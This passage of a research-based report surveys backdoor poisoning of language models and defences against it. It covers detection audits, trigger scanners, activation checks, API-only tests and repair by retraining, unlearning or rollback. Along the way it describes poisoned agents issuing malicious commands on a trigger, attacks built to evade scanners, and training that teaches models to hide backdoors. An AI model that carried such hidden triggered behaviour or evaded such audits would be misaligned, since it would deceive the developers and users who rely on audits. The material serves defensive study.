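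Clean fine-tuning can make this backdoor easier to trigger. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. A pretrained model has not learned the format of a conversation, and fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent. The clean examples presumably contained few such paths, so they did little to counteract the poison.

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. On ordinary tasks, the largest poisoned models chose the correct first token of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, so tests of ability would not have revealed the poisoning.

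### Comparing a tuned model with its base

An auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can start by examining what fine-tuning changed. Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect, published in October 2026, for attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, in which a particular kind of task triggers the behaviour. The auditor must be able to query both the tuned model and its base, and needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The method does not use the training data or the weights.

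The audit starts with 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues every prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then process this same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities at each position:

difference = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p is the tuned model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. The difference is 0 if the models assign the same probabilities and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The auditor averages the difference for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

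Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the auditor next examines what the models write. A program collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's, ignoring words that repeat the prompt. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning and names the task and the string. For one model, the string was "guatemala", which appeared in 87% of its poems.

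Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of them and a wrong task for one. It detected 45 of the 53 strong attacks, in which at least 60% of responses contained the planted content, but only 11 of the other 55. The same 60% threshold defines both a successful attack and a detection, which partly explains the better result on strong attacks. If a model mentioned an attacker's brand in half its poems, the attack would count as failed, and the audit could easily miss it.

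False alarms were rare. In each of three repeats, the audit flagged the same one of 30 clean models, because that model's summaries kept using the phrase "make sure". A person could easily dismiss that alarm, which would be harder if the audit gave only a score. The low rate depended on the shortlist. When the researchers instead searched all 141 tasks for recurring strings, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

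The results depended heavily on the assumptions:

| Condition | Correct task reported |
|---|---|
| Clean training data from 20 tasks | 8 of 12 models |
| Clean training data from 40 or 100 tasks | At most 2 of 12 |
| The same, with ten tasks on the shortlist | 8 of 12 |
| Original instructions | 55 of 108 |
| Rephrased instructions | 34 of 108 |
| Poisoned task missing from the list | 0 of 108; 100 passed as clean |

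Rephrasing also weakened the attacks, which explains part of that drop. The longer shortlist takes 3.3 times as much computation in the second stage. With three tasks, generating the tuned model's responses takes about seven minutes on one H100 processor, so computing time is a small obstacle. A determined attacker is a bigger obstacle, since one of the attacks Sun and colleagues designed to evade the search kept a success rate above 60% without being flagged. The comparison would also miss poison already in the base model, because both models would show it.

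### Searching for a trigger

Other scanners try to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Some of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then extracts strings that recur in the continuations and tests each one as a possible trigger.

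The scanner adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and scores it by three changes in the model. When the string is a real trigger, attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, carries little from it to the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable and differs more from the usual answer. A final test checks whether the ten best candidates change what the model writes. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the behaviour.

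Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with backdoors that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also flag none about 5% of the time. On 12 poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, the researchers report detection rates of 83% for their scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, while ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in its prompt.

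These results do not hold for every kind of poison. When Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models with task-based poisoning, it flagged none. The median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones. The leaked text contained fragments of the planted content for all 18 models, but there was no trigger to reconstruct. Even when models had explicit triggers, the scanner flagged only two of four.

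Li and colleagues found a similar problem with BEAT, a detector that uses only queries to look for signs that a trigger has disrupted a model's refusals. It failed on six models whose backdoors changed the label given to a text, because those attacks did not involve refusals.

A benchmark can hide gaps in a scanner's abilities if all its backdoors are alike. In one evaluation of 125 models in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the standard backdoors used random sentences as both triggers and outputs. A scanner could score well on backdoors like these and still fail to find a political slant.

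A trigger may also leave traces that can be found without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights alone. The models were small by current standards, with about 360 million weights, and an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it.

### Inspecting internal activity

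An auditor with the weights can also check whether a model processes some prompts unusually. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. The clean model was not trained to copy the hidden behaviour, so prompts close to the trigger should rank high.

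One test model quoted Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts meant to trigger this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while related prompts that should not trigger it scored 3.7 above. The method's ranking of the prompt groups scored 0.78 for this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores 0.18. It scored only 0.40 for a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, perhaps because few natural prompts resemble such a string. The test set favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers had manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

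Simple classifiers trained on activations can work very well in controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which such classifiers detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. But a related method that Sun and colleagues used to find responses containing planted content reached only 51.9%.

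More access to the model did not help auditors find the poisoned task either. Comparing token probabilities put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of 108 models, but comparing attention outputs did so for only 29, and comparing hidden states for 25. Using internal signals, auditors could find the task in all 108 models only if they also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, which few auditors would have.

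*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger and found that the internal features that best detected the trigger often did not cause the switch. A developer could use such a feature to block suspicious prompts, but removing it might leave the backdoor in place. Even an auditor who knows the behaviour may not be able to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

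### What a customer can test through an API

A customer with only API access can test a model by changing names or wording in a question and comparing the answers. If the service also offers the base model and returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, the customer can run Localize-and-Detect. Using those five probabilities and the combined probability of the rest, its first stage shortlisted the correct task for 76 of 108 models, about as many as when it used every token's probability.

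Another test needs only prompts and answers. The customer writes a prompt containing examples that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected behaviour. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), a backdoored model readily learns this pairing even if most of the examples contradict it, while a clean model follows the majority. ICLScan uses this effect, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it could detect their fixed-output backdoors only when they gave it the exact output, so it can help check for a suspected behaviour but not discover an unknown one.

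| Check | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about chosen subjects or triggers | Answers from the model | Anything the tester does not think to ask |
| Second-trigger test | Answers, and knowledge of the behaviour | Unknown behaviours |
| Localize-and-Detect | Answers and probabilities from the tuned model and its base | Poison in the base; tasks not on the list |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Task-based poison; triggers that vary |
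| Activation matching | Weights of the suspect and of a clean model | Triggers unlike any test prompt |

Someone who uses a finished chatbot without access to its base model can run only the first two checks. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on proprietary models available only through an API. Even for open models, Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

### Ways to repair a model

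The most reliable repair is to retrain from before the poisoned stage, without the poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models pretrained without the poison never gave the malicious command. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the repair may take only one more fine-tuning job, but repeating pretraining takes much more computation. Pretraining the paper's 4-billion-weight model took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours, while all the later stages took about 100 in total.

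If the developer removes every poisoned example and retrains the model, nothing learned from those examples can remain in it. The hard part is finding them all, as with the museum's false opening year.

Further clean training takes much less compute, but general-purpose training may leave the backdoor intact, as it did in the agents. Training aimed at the backdoor behaviour works better, but the developer has to know what to correct. Souly and colleagues used corrective examples successfully against their language-switching backdoor. In Pythia, the correction worked whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

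Training against a behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which this method made backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a variant that disturbs the model's activations during training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

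Unlearning tries to achieve the same result as retraining with less computation, usually by adjusting the finished model to cancel the influence of selected examples. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) discusses tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the examples to forget were all poisoned. Even so, existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour caused by the poison, across several attacks and types of model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also reports that leading methods have failed, but it relies on the same work and so isn't independent evidence.

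*DUP* (2025) reports better results from a method that first detects the poisoned examples and then trains an adapter to remove their effect. Training only a few weights reduces the computation needed, but the method's success depends on detecting the right examples. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that if an attacker tampers with the unlearning process, a model can seem to have forgotten something but still reproduce it when a trigger appears.

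A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o, although nobody had poisoned the update. A fine-tuning customer can go back to the base model immediately and lose only the tuning. Poison from pretraining is harder to remove this way, though few experiments have tested it. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will arrive on average after 0.4% of the training, so a checkpoint saved before then would be almost untrained.

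A developer might still be able to restart from a checkpoint saved after the model had seen some of the poison. After 30% of the training, the model would have seen about 75 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The developer could then repeat the remaining 70% without the poison. This would be riskier if the poison taught a false fact or a slant, which may need no minimum number of examples.

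### Checking that the behaviour is gone

After unlearning or further training, a developer has to test whether the behaviour is gone, and a small test can easily miss what remains. When 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned (2,500 documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. If each of those prompts produced it exactly once in 32 attempts, a tester who took one response to each of 1,000 prompts would expect 0.4 malicious commands and would see none about 65% of the time, even with the correct trigger in every prompt.

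The developer should sample the model many times on varied prompts, including different system prompts and approximate versions of the trigger. If possible, they should run the same prompts on a model retrained without the poison. They can also train the model further on harmless data, because a behaviour that was merely suppressed may come back. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this test on models whose pretraining had made them more or less aligned. The differences that remained after post-training generally stayed the same, and there was no sign of a suppressed tendency returning. All these tests could still miss a backdoor if nobody knew its trigger.

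*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures leave the poison in the model, but they can stop a malicious command even if nobody knows what triggered it.
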